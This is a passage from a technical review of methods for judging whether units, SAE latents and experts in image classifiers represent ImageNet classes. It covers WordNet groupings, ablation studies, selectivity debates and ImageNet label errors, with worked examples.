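This is good evidence that the score agrees with human judgement for typical pairs, but weaker evidence that the WordNet part helps. Dong and colleagues don't report how often entropy would have agreed with the volunteers. They also set $\sigma$ to 1, so the credit falls very quickly with distance. Two classes with the same parent are two steps apart and get a credit of 0.14, but at four steps the credit is 0.0003. Killer whales and grey whales are five steps apart in the full hierarchy. The whale unit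 and the unit for grey whales and quilts would therefore both score 0.50 on the images they fire on, the tie that the grouping was meant to break. With $\sigma = 3$, the whale unit would score 0.62 and the other would stay at 0.50.

Each class has only 50 validation images, so a unit's top 500 images must come from at least ten classes. The highest possible score at $\sigma = 1$ is about 0.22, which requires ten classes with the same parent. The bird neuron's 0.17 is close to this maximum. A perfect detector of killer whales would have 450 images of other classes among its top 500, and if those were a random mixture, it would score about 0.01, well below the neuron for yellow objects. Using training images or fewer top images would fix this problem.

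Dong and colleagues also used the score to study 500,000 adversarial images they had made, which are photographs with changes too small for people to notice that cause a classifier to predict a chosen wrong class. The higher a neuron scored on ordinary photographs, the more the adversarial images that activated it most strongly shared a predicted class instead of real content. For example, a VGG-16 neuron that seemed to detect birds' heads responded to pictures of other objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to altered pictures of real birds. A unit that seems to detect a family of classes can therefore track what the network is about to predict more closely than the object in the photograph. Labelled photographs alone rarely show the difference, because the network usually classifies them correctly.

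### Where WordNet and appearance disagree

All three methods take their relationships between classes from WordNet. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) describes three problems that result from WordNet being a hierarchy of word meanings, not of objects. Some synsets group things by function, so umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings" although they look different. The level of detail varies, with 25 times as many nodes under "dog" as under "cat", so the number of steps between two classes is a poor guide to how different they are. A synset can also have several parents, so families can overlap without one containing the other.

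"BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift" revises the WordNet hierarchy by hand. It removes synsets such as "covering" that carry no visual information, places categories of similar breadth at the same depth, gives every node a single parent and drops some classes that didn't fit. To test the result, crowd workers saw example images from two unnamed groups and assigned new images to one of them. They did consistently better with the revised groups than with groups made directly from WordNet. The revised hierarchy is probably the better default for scoring visual units, but it still reflects the judgement of three researchers, and a unit for one of the dropped classes needs a separate check.

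*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives a rough estimate of how often a grouping by meaning rejects a visually coherent unit. Its method, one of the two that La Rosa and colleagues compared with their own, labels each neuron with a logical formula such as "water OR river, AND NOT blue". The search starts from single concepts and adds one at a time with AND, OR or NOT, keeping the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, raising the maximum formula length from one concept to ten increased the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

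They then inspected 128 neurons and their formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 fell into three groups:

| Type of meaningful neuron | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts related in both appearance and meaning | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| Concepts related in appearance only | 28 | Cradle, bus or fire escape |
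| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |

The neuron that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes seems to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A test based on WordNet's hierarchy of meanings would class it as incoherent, along with the other 27 neurons in its group and the 40 polysemantic neurons. Yet 28 of these 68 neurons, about four in ten, are visually coherent. The proportion on ImageNet could be quite different, because the network was trained to recognise scenes and the judgements were subjective. Even so, low ontological coverage clearly isn't enough to call a unit polysemantic.

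Logical formulas can't replace a grouping of related classes. "Grey whale OR quilt" describes the polysemantic unit perfectly, with an IoU of 1, but a person still has to decide whether the two classes belong together.

Another option is to group classes by how similarly a neural network responds to them. Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues (2018), in *A Visual Distance for WordNet*, mark each of a network's features as unusually high, typical or unusually low for each image, then take each feature's most common mark across a class's images. The similarity of two classes is the number of features that are unusually high for both, divided by the number that are unusually high for at least one. In a preliminary analysis of the 50,000 validation images, synsets from the same semantic family shared more of these features than synsets from different families, such as goats and cars. They left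 a full comparison with WordNet distances for future work.

Visual distances could give proper credit to a unit that responds to both whales and sharks, but they may be circular. If the distances come from the network under study, a unit that fires on both whales and quilts helps make those classes look similar. Distances from a different network are safer, although two networks trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes. Grouping classes that a classifier often confuses has the same problem. It also requires enough errors to count, and with 50 images per class, an accurate classifier may rarely or never confuse most pairs.

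A language model could sort the 1,000 class names into families or judge whether a unit's list of classes is coherent. It might find links that WordNet lacks, such as "things with vertical rails", but it might also find a link in almost any list. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for a related task, deciding whether individual words and word fragments belonged to medicine, mathematics or remote sensing. The model sometimes assigned meaningless fragments to these fields, including "ness" to medicine. Mixing in lists of randomly chosen classes would show how often a model judges a random list coherent.

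### Fixing the groups in advance

Researchers should choose the grouping before they look at the units, whatever its source. Otherwise, they can fit any unit perfectly by grouping the classes it fires on, and people are good at inventing names for such groups. For example, someone who sees a unit that responds to whales and quilts might call it a detector of "large rounded shapes". Trying WordNet, BREEDS and a visual grouping in turn and reporting only the best result is a milder form of the same mistake.

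An invented group would pass a test on new images, because a unit that fires on whales and quilts will probably fire on new photographs of them too. Testing on new classes is more demanding. For their benchmarks, Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise groups such as "dog" from some of the classes in each group and tested them on the others. In most cases accuracy fell by more than 30%, even though crowd workers coped well with the same change.

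One can test whether a unit responds to dogs in general by choosing the best "dog" unit using 60 breeds and measuring its recall on the other 60. A general dog unit should have about the same recall on both halves, while a unit for a few similar breeds should have much lower recall on the second. This test works only for families with enough classes, so it can't be used for whales.

It's also best to count families separately from classes. The whale unit meets an F1 threshold of 0.5 for both whale classes and adds two to class coverage, but a perfect dog unit adds nothing. Crediting the dog unit with all 120 breeds would be no better, because it doesn't distinguish between them. Family coverage, the share of a fixed list of families that have a good enough unit, avoids both problems. The list should state how many classes each family contains, since the numbers vary widely.

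### Families with missing members

Feature absorption can make a real family unit look like a single-class detector. If a separate killer whale latent takes over all the killer whale images, the whale latent fires only on grey whales, but its ontological coverage is still 1. Absorption has less effect in large families, where a dog latent that misses one breed still has a coverage of 119/120.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, test for absorption by comparing latents with each other instead of with labels. They start from a graph that links general "parent" latents to more specific "children". One of their scores is the share of images activating a child that also activate its parent:

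$$s_{ai}(p,c) = P(\text{parent } p \text{ is active} \mid \text{child } c \text{ is active}) .$$

With a whale latent as the parent and a killer whale latent as the child, complete absorption gives a score of 0, and a proper hierarchy gives a score near 1. In soft absorption, the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger, which a table that records only whether units fire can't show. A second score measures this as the rank correlation between the parent's response and the strongest response among its children, over images that activate at least one child.

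To check whether a parent's children belong together, one study averages the embeddings of each child's top images, weighted by activation, and measures how similar the averages are. This method needs no fixed taxonomy, so it can accept a family that WordNet lacks. In SAEs trained on visual data, the study found a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically damaged those hierarchies. Before deciding that an SAE has no whale latent, one should therefore check whether a general latent and a specific one together cover the family.

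### Do related classes share experts?

One can also start from the classes and check whether related ones activate the same units. Marsili and colleagues did this for three mixture-of-experts models that process both images and text. In these models, a router sends each image patch to a few experts. They sampled 100 images from each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet.

They built a set of experts for each class in two steps. An expert is active on an image if the router sends it at least $m$ of the image's patches, and it belongs to the class's set if it is active on at least 60% of the class's images. They repeated this for $m$ = 3, 5, 8, 12 and 16, and for every layer. The overlap between the sets $S_a$ and $S_b$ of two classes is

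$$J(a,b) = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}, \qquad Z(a,b) = \frac{J(a,b) - \mu_{a,b}}{\sigma_J} .$$

Here $\mu_{a,b}$ is the average overlap of the two classes with all the other classes, and $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of $J$ over all pairs. The adjustment matters because some experts are active for nearly every class. For example, if two classes have an overlap of 0.50 but their average overlap with other classes is 0.45, the raw overlap is weak evidence that the two are related.

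For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the main model in the study, $Z$ had a correlation of −0.380 with WordNet distance over all 19,900 pairs of classes. The distance was the Wu–Palmer measure, which depends on how deep in the hierarchy two classes' common ancestor lies. The correlations were −0.343 for Gemma-4 26B-A4B and −0.349 for Kimi-VL-A3B. Related classes therefore tend to share experts in all three models, but WordNet distance accounts for only about 14% of the variation in overlap in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

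Marsili and colleagues argue that related classes share experts because of their meaning and not just their appearance. They point to pairs such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers, which look different but activate similar experts. In some middle layers, several of their five related pairs had a $Z$ above 3. This is suggestive, but five chosen pairs can't settle the question, and tabby cats and golden retrievers look partly alike because both are furry. The researchers compared meaning with colour and patch position only for whole types of image, such as medical scans, not for object classes. Adding a visual distance for all 19,900 pairs of classes would be a better test.

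$Z$ also describes a pair of classes, so it doesn't show what an individual expert responds to. Two whale classes could have a high overlap because they share an expert for whales or because they share several experts for sea animals. The unit-by-class table can distinguish these cases by showing which other classes activate the shared experts.

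## Testing whether class predictions depend on the unit

A unit can fire on every limousine in the validation set and on nothing else, yet the classifier's predictions may not depend on it. Later layers may give its output a weight close to zero, or other units may carry the same information. The scores so far measure which images activate a unit, so they can't show whether a prediction depends on it. Testing that requires changing the unit and seeing whether the prediction changes.

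### A second unit-by-class table

The usual change is ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution or replacing it with a constant. One first records the classifier's accuracy on each class, $y_c$. One then ablates unit $u$, runs the validation images again and records the new accuracies, $\hat y_c^{(u)}$. After repeating this for every unit, the drops

$$D_{u,c} = y_c - \hat y_c^{(u)}$$

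form a second table with the same rows and columns as the first. If a row has one large value and 999 values near zero, the classifier needs that unit for one class only. If a column has no large values, the classifier can recognise that class without any one of the units.

If ablation sets a unit to zero, the two tables constrain each other, because ablation changes nothing on images where the unit was already at zero. A class can therefore lose accuracy only if the unit fires on some of its images, though the unit may fire on them without affecting accuracy.

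This also greatly reduces the compute needed to test SAEs. Testing 8,192 latents on 50,000 images would take about 410 million runs of the later layers. With $k = 32$, at most 1.6 million latent-image pairs have a nonzero response, and only those need a run.

Each class has 50 validation images, so its accuracy moves in steps of two percentage points, and the largest drop in a row is biased upward. If an ablation makes 500 randomly chosen images wrong that were right before, the average class loses half an image, or one point, but the worst-affected of the 1,000 classes typically loses four, or eight points. As with the best unit for a class, it helps to pick the most damaged class on one set of images and measure its drop on another.

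Accuracy also misses changes that don't alter the top prediction. If the probability of "limousine" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy stays the same. Recording the average change in the class's probability, or in the gap between its score and the highest score among the other classes, would show the effect and make the table less noisy.

### Replacement values and backup units

The choice of replacement value matters most for units that are always active. If a unit stays near 5 on every image, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with class information. Setting the unit to its mean removes only its variation between images. The two methods are nearly the same for a sparse unit, such as the limousine unit from the scoring examples, which has a mean of 0.0056 over the validation set.

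Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. As they ablated more channels, setting them to their means hurt performance more than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that channels with a ReLU are often at zero anyway, so a small constant response on every image is a more unusual input to the next layer. Neither method is always safer, so it's worth running both, because a drop for a class that appears under only one may be due to the replacement value.

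With an SAE, it is best to edit the original activation vector and not the reconstruction:

$$x' = x - (z_u - b)\, w_u ,$$

where $z_u$ is the latent's response, $w_u$ its decoder column and $b$ the replacement value, either zero or the latent's mean. This keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from counting as an effect of the latent. In a TopK SAE, one should also make the change after the TopK step, because otherwise another latent would take the vacant place.

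Backup units are a harder problem because ablating one unit at a time can hide their effect. Suppose a classifier's score for "quilt" is $3u_1 + 3u_2$, both units have a response of 1 on every quilt image, and the highest-scoring other class scores 2. The quilt score is 6 with both units, 3 with either one and 0 with neither. Ablating either unit alone therefore doesn't reduce accuracy on quilts, but ablating both makes every quilt prediction wrong.

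Real networks have some redundancy of this kind. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, others to particular classes and some to none, and that several units can represent the same feature. A drop of zero therefore shows that the classifier can work without the unit, though it may still use it.

### The dispute over class-selective units

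In 2018, researchers began to dispute whether class-selective units matter. Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each unit, they compared its class selectivity index with how much the network's average test loss rose when they set the unit to zero.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the harm done by ablating it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Almost all of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, ablating selective channels did no more harm than ablating others. The results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues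 suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them to understand networks may be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) responded by measuring accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene with 200 validation images each. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50%.

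In that layer, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from averaging across classes. When all classes have the same number of images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops. If the figures for youth hostels and bedrooms are percentage points, those two drops together lower overall accuracy by 38/365, or about 0.1 points, which is half of the bed unit's total effect. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a unit whose removal took one class from 80% to zero would lower overall accuracy by 0.08 points. A unit whose removal lowered every class's accuracy by half a point would look about six times as important by this measure.

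Measuring importance by average damage therefore makes unselective units rank higher almost by construction. Zhou and colleagues found that, within a single network, ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more. The two groups' ablation results are mostly compatible, and they disagree mainly about what makes a unit important.

Averaging is a weaker explanation for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where each class makes up about a tenth of the images. Losing one class would lower average accuracy by up to about ten percentage points, which would be easy to see. Backup units could explain why the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network showed no relationship. The selectivity index could also be the reason, since it is a poor guide to whether a unit detects a class.

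Zhou and colleagues also checked that their result wasn't just an effect of picking the worst class out of hundreds. They rotated a layer's activations at random and ablated the new directions one at a time. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, ablating the original units caused larger maximum class drops than ablating the random directions. Chance can inflate the maximum for both, so this comparison is more convincing than the size of the drops alone.

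To measure how much a class depends on a group of units, the researchers removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered class accuracy by about 28% on average across classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that a modest number of units carries much of what the network uses for a class. However, the comparison with random units is somewhat too easy to beat, because those units weren't chosen by searching for damaging ones, and a search can pick units that look damaging by chance. The method can also miss units that back each other up. In the quilt example, removing either unit alone changes no predictions, so a search based on accuracy would not favor either one at the start. A search based on the class's score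 would find both.

### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Ablation can't settle whether networks need selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity during training instead. They minimised

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI},$$

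where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index, taken first within each convolutional layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

The table shows results for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Setting | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
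| No control ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = -1$ | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = -3$ | 0.12 | About the same as with no control |
| Reward, $\alpha = 5$ | Not listed, but above 0.35 | About 25% |

Cutting selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by two points. Stronger penalties on selectivity became harmful only when the mean selectivity index had fallen to about 0.10. Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 while accuracy dropped by only 2%.

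The penalty might move class information from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty seems to have reduced selectivity in general. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed. Class-selective combinations therefore probably survived near the output, even though individual units became less selective.

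These experiments show that a network can classify images well with neurons that are much less selective, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective neurons. A network that learned a waterfall unit may depend on it even if another network would do equally well without one. Leavitt and Morcos reported average accuracy, so their results don't show whether the penalty helped all classes or helped some and hurt others.

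Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s over 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set. It rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell in the first three of the network's four modules but stayed high in the last.

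In the fully trained networks, they removed channels either at random or starting with the most selective. Random removal did more damage in the first three modules, which agrees with the 2018 result of Morcos and colleagues, but removing the most selective channels first did more damage in the last module. One would expect class detectors to matter there, because that module's output feeds the final classification.

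Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity ($\alpha = -20$) to the first three modules. The penalty clearly reduced final accuracy when applied from the start of training, but had almost no effect when applied from the fifth epoch or, in a further test, after only one epoch. They conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from a brief phase in which they helped the network learn.

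This account fits the evidence well for early and middle layers, but that evidence comes from one architecture and measures overall accuracy. A selective channel in the third module could still be essential to one class without affecting these results. The dispute also concerns neurons, whereas an SAE is trained after the classifier and doesn't change it. Knowing whether networks benefit from selective neurons therefore tells us little about whether a classifier uses the direction that a particular SAE latent represents, which has to be tested by ablating the latent.

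### Scoring how concentrated the damage is

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* reduces each row of the ablation table to one number. The experimenters set the weight matrix of expert $n$ to zero, leave everything else unchanged and calculate the relative loss of accuracy on each class:

$$d_c^{(n)} = \frac{y_c - \hat y_c^{(n)}}{y_c} .$$

A value of 1 means that the class has lost all its accuracy, and 0 means that nothing has changed. The class-level polysemanticity score is the distance between these losses and the pattern of a perfect one-class expert:

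$$p^{(n)} = \big\lVert d^{(n)} - e^{(n)} \big\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\big(1 - d_{\max}^{(n)}\big)^2 + \sum_{c \ne c^*} \big(d_c^{(n)}\big)^2} ,$$

where $c^*$ is the class with the largest loss, $d_{\max}^{(n)}$ is that loss, and $e^{(n)}$ is 1 for $c^*$ and 0 for every other class. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that ablating an expert lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.20 on class A and from 0.70 to 0.63 on class B, and changes nothing else. The relative losses are 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and 0.07/0.70 = 0.10, so the score is

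$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.75)^2 + 0.10^2} = \sqrt{0.0725} \approx 0.27 .$$

The table compares this expert with four others.

| Effect of ablating the expert | Score |
|---|---|
| One class loses everything | 0 |
| Class A loses 75%, class B loses 10% | 0.27 |
| One class loses 2% | 0.98 |
| Two classes lose everything | 1.00 |
| 31 classes lose everything | 5.48 |

An expert with almost no effect and an expert that two classes depend on completely both score close to 1, so the score can't distinguish them. Small changes across many classes can also raise the score. If an otherwise perfect one-class expert changes the result on one of 40 correctly classified images in each of 100 other classes, its score rises from 0 to 0.25. Reporting the largest loss separately, along with its share of all the losses, avoids these ambiguities. In the worked example, the largest loss is 0.75 and its share is 0.75/0.85,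 or 88%.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, on ImageNet with 32 to 1,024 experts. They averaged the score over all experts whose removal changed the accuracy of at least one class. In both models, the average fell steadily as the number of experts grew, whether the experts formed the last layer or the one before it. This matches the images, which suggested that experts in layers with more experts handle fewer kinds of object.

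As with the images, the score should fall as the number of experts grows, simply because there are fewer classes per expert. If each class relied entirely on one expert and the classes were evenly spread, the score would be about 5.5 with 32 experts, about 1.7 with 256 and close to 0 with 1,024. The score could also fall towards 1 because each expert matters less when there are more of them. Only an average well below 1 would rule out this explanation.

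The paper's plots for individual experts show larger losses concentrated on fewer classes in the larger layers. But they include only experts whose removal changed some class's accuracy by at least 0.5, so they provide little evidence about experts with weak effects.

Ablating an expert sets its weights to zero but leaves the other experts' coefficients unchanged. If an image is routed to only one expert in the last layer, with a coefficient of 1, removing that expert sets all 1,000 class scores to zero. The prediction is then arbitrary, regardless of what the expert had computed. In such cases the ablation mostly repeats what the coefficients already showed about which images the expert handles. Sending the same images to a different expert would better test whether the first one has learned something special about the class.

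### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Many of the models in this literature have no ImageNet classifier of their own. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for SAEs trained on language models, gets around this with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether an input belongs to one class. The method has four steps:

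1. Train a probe for each class on the model's activations and record its accuracy, $A_j$.
2. For each class $i$, pick a fixed number of latents that contribute most to its probe's output.
3. Ablate those latents and measure the accuracy of every probe again. Let $A_{j \mid i}$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ after ablating the latents for class $i$.
4. Subtract the average drop for the other classes from the average drop for the targeted class.

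Written with drops as positive numbers, the score is

$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\big(A_i - A_{i \mid i}\big) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j}\,\big(A_j - A_{j \mid i}\big) .$$

A high score requires latents that matter to their own class and to few others. Unlike the polysemanticity score, it is 0 when the ablation has no effect. The following made-up drops show how it works:

| Latents ablated | Killer whale probe | Grey whale probe | Quilt probe |
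|---|---|---|---|
| Killer whale | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Grey whale | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Quilt | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The targeted drops average 0.30 and the other six average 0.06, so the score is 0.24. The two whale classes share latents, which lowers the score noticeably with only three classes.

With 1,000 classes, the drop of 0.20 for grey whales would be one of 999 side effects of ablating the killer whale latents and would add only 0.0002 to their average. Overall accuracy was a poor test of selective neurons for the same reason. Reporting the largest side effect for each class as well as the average would reveal shared latents.

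On ImageNet, the probes also need test sets with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the class. In the full validation set, always predicting "no" is 99.9% accurate, so a probe's accuracy would barely change even if all the information about its class were destroyed.

The method tests whether the probe depends on the latents, not whether the model does, because a layer can contain information that a probe can read but later layers don't use. For an ImageNet classifier, one can use the classifier's own predictions instead of a probe's. For models such as DINOv2, a probe may be the only option, and the conclusion should then be about the information in the layer.

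### Changing a unit through generated images

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) studied what a unit contributes by changing its activation, generating the corresponding picture and giving that picture to the classifier. They worked mainly with the 2,048 units in the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. To generate the pictures, they used a linear regression to map these units' activations to the internal code of StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates images of all the ImageNet classes.

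The test covered five dog breeds, with 100 images of each. A unit counted as relevant to a breed if changing it altered the average probability of that breed by more than 0.15. Some units were relevant to just one breed, and a few were relevant to several. No unit reached the threshold for border collies. The unit shared by the most breeds seemed to control colour or snout length, and changing it could switch the predicted class.

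The border collie result shows that a classifier can recognise a class without depending heavily on any one unit. A "unique" unit is relevant to only one of the five breeds, but it may also matter to some of the other 995 classes. The threshold of 0.15 is also arbitrary. A drop from 0.95 to 0.75 exceeds it but leaves the prediction the same, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.41 may change the prediction without exceeding it.

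The method is also less direct than ablation. Changing one unit produces a new picture, which may change many other units when the classifier processes it. The result shows how the classifier reacts to the visual feature linked to the unit. Wehrheim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested this only on generated images. The unit's direct effect is easy to calculate in this layer, since only a linear layer follows. Changing unit $u$ by $\delta$ changes the score of class $c$ by exactly $W_{c,u}\,\delta$, where $W_{c,u}$ is the weight between them. Comparing this direct effect with the effect of the new picture would show how much of the change in score comes from the unit itself.

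### When responses and interventions disagree

Zhou and colleagues most directly tested whether responses predict the effects of ablation. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 scene classes, which class's accuracy would fall most when the unit was removed. The classifier was trained on units from three copies of AlexNet and was right for 38% of the units in two other copies. Using the match between units and labelled visual concepts gave 39%.

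That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so the two tables share information. Still, the prediction was wrong for about 60% of units. Some of these errors are probably near misses, such as predicting "bedroom" when the unit mattered slightly more for "youth hostel". Others may reflect real differences between what a unit responds to and which class predictions depend on it.

One reason for such differences is that a unit can matter to a class without being a good detector of it. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responded to signs on a white background was important for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The unit didn't detect any single class, but the network used its response as evidence for these classes. So the ablation results don't contradict Gale and colleagues, who found no near-perfect object detectors among AlexNet's neurons.

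| Responses | Effect of ablation | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | That class loses accuracy | The classifier uses the unit for the class | Repeat on new images |
| One class | No loss | Backup units, small later weights or a wide margin over rival classes | Ablate similar units together and record changes in scores |
| Many classes | One class loses accuracy | The other classes have more clues to fall back on | Look at the images whose predictions changed |
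| Many classes | Many classes lose accuracy | A shared feature, or an unsuitable replacement value | Compare zero and mean ablation |

When a unit's activations and its ablation results disagree, how much that matters depends on how the unit will be used. A unit that fires only on limousines can still be used to find them in a collection of photographs, even if ablating it has no effect. It would be a poor choice for changing how the classifier labels them.

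## How ImageNet's labels distort the scores, and scoring without labels

All the class scores so far treat a photograph's single label as a complete and correct account of what it shows. ImageNet's labels are often incomplete or wrong because of how the organisers collected them. They used web searches to find candidate photographs for each class, and annotators checked whether the class was present. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that annotators were told to ignore other objects and didn't know what the other classes were.

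### Photographs with several objects

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that between 15% and 21% of validation images show objects from more than one class. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other classes.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels that allow for this. Six image models generated candidate labels, and five people judged each candidate for the 24,889 images where the models' labels didn't all match the original. The resulting "ReaL" set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. About 29% of the re-annotated images had several objects or an object with several synonymous classes. If that means 29% of the 24,889, it is about 14% of the validation set, close to the range from Kisel and colleagues.

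Such images can both lower specificity and raise coverage. In the ReaL labels, 87% of desktop computers appear with a monitor. A unit that detected monitors perfectly would fire on all 50 "monitor" images and on about 43 of the 50 "desktop computer" images. Even if no other class contained a monitor, the unit's precision for "monitor" would be 0.54 and its F1 0.70. Its F1 for "desktop computer" would be 0.60, so at an F1 threshold of 0.5 it would count as covering a class that it doesn't detect.

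The ReaL labels fix the first problem. If a firing counts as correct whenever the class is among the image's labels, the monitor detector's precision returns to 1.00. This requires counting images directly, because classes no longer have equal sizes. For label entropy, an image with three labels can give a third of its weight to each. But the false credit for "desktop computer" remains, because those images do contain monitors. Detecting it requires images of desktop computers without a monitor, and the validation set has only about seven.

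### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and people to check them, and estimated an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a rate of 6% for ImageNet's validation set. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found, in a re-annotation of 625 classes, that about 5% of images have no correct ImageNet label.

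The corrected labels are an improvement on the originals, but they can't be treated as ground truth either. The original labels agree with the ReaL labels on 90% of the images that have a ReaL label, and some of the disagreements are probably mistakes by the ReaL raters. When Kisel and colleagues compared earlier corrections, only 33% of the validation images had the same label in every study that reviewed them.

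ImageNet's label errors are concentrated in certain classes. Evenly spread errors would do little harm. If 3 of a class's 50 images were mislabeled and 3 real examples were labeled as other classes, a perfect detector would still have an F1 of 0.94. But an expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues found that only 68% of "mink" images were correct, along with 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (one of 50) of "black-footed ferret". Of those 50 "black-footed ferret" images, 40 show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own.

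A perfect black-footed ferret detector would therefore have a recall of 2% and an F1 of about 0.04. A perfect domestic ferret detector would fire on those 40 images, about 20 polecats and about 5 weasels. Its F1 for "black-footed ferret" would be 0.70, so the class would count as covered by a detector for a different animal.

Some labels also mean different things in the training and validation sets. Training images of "canoe" mostly show canoes, but all 50 validation images show kayaks. A good canoe detector may therefore look useless if it is chosen on training images and scored on validation images, as recommended earlier. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. A unit that recognises only that building would have an F1 of 0.81.

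797 validation images are also exact copies of training images that have a different label. The organisers had removed duplicates, but apparently only within each class.

Comparing each unit's recall for a class on training and validation images should expose cases like the canoes. The ferrets have wrong labels in both sets, so someone has to look at the images. A quick general check is to recompute coverage without the classes that audits have flagged and see how much the score changes.

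### Near-duplicate classes

Some pairs of ImageNet classes overlap so much that no sensible unit could separate them. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that ImageNet class show sunglasses, which also have their own class. "Laptop" and "notebook" overlap too. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, labelled 36% of the training images in the "laptop" class as laptops and 45% as notebooks.

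Kisel and colleagues list 151 problem classes in 48 groups. The groups also include classes that contain other classes and classes that usually appear together. Beyer and colleagues counted 253 ambiguous classes, leaving out fine-grained animal classes. For these 253 classes, a model that picked one of an image's valid labels at random would match the original label less than 90% of the time.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet often beat that supposed ceiling. Picking at random would be right for about 30% of desktop computers, but two of the best models in the study reached 71%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned quirks of the labelling process. A unit that separates laptops from notebooks may therefore be responding to the style of the photographs.

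The usual correction is to merge the two classes and rescore the unit. Suppose a unit fires on 44 "sunglass" images, 46 "sunglasses" images and one image from each of ten other classes.

| Score | "Sunglass" | "Sunglasses" | Merged class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the class | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Images on which the unit fires | 44 | 46 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
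| F1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

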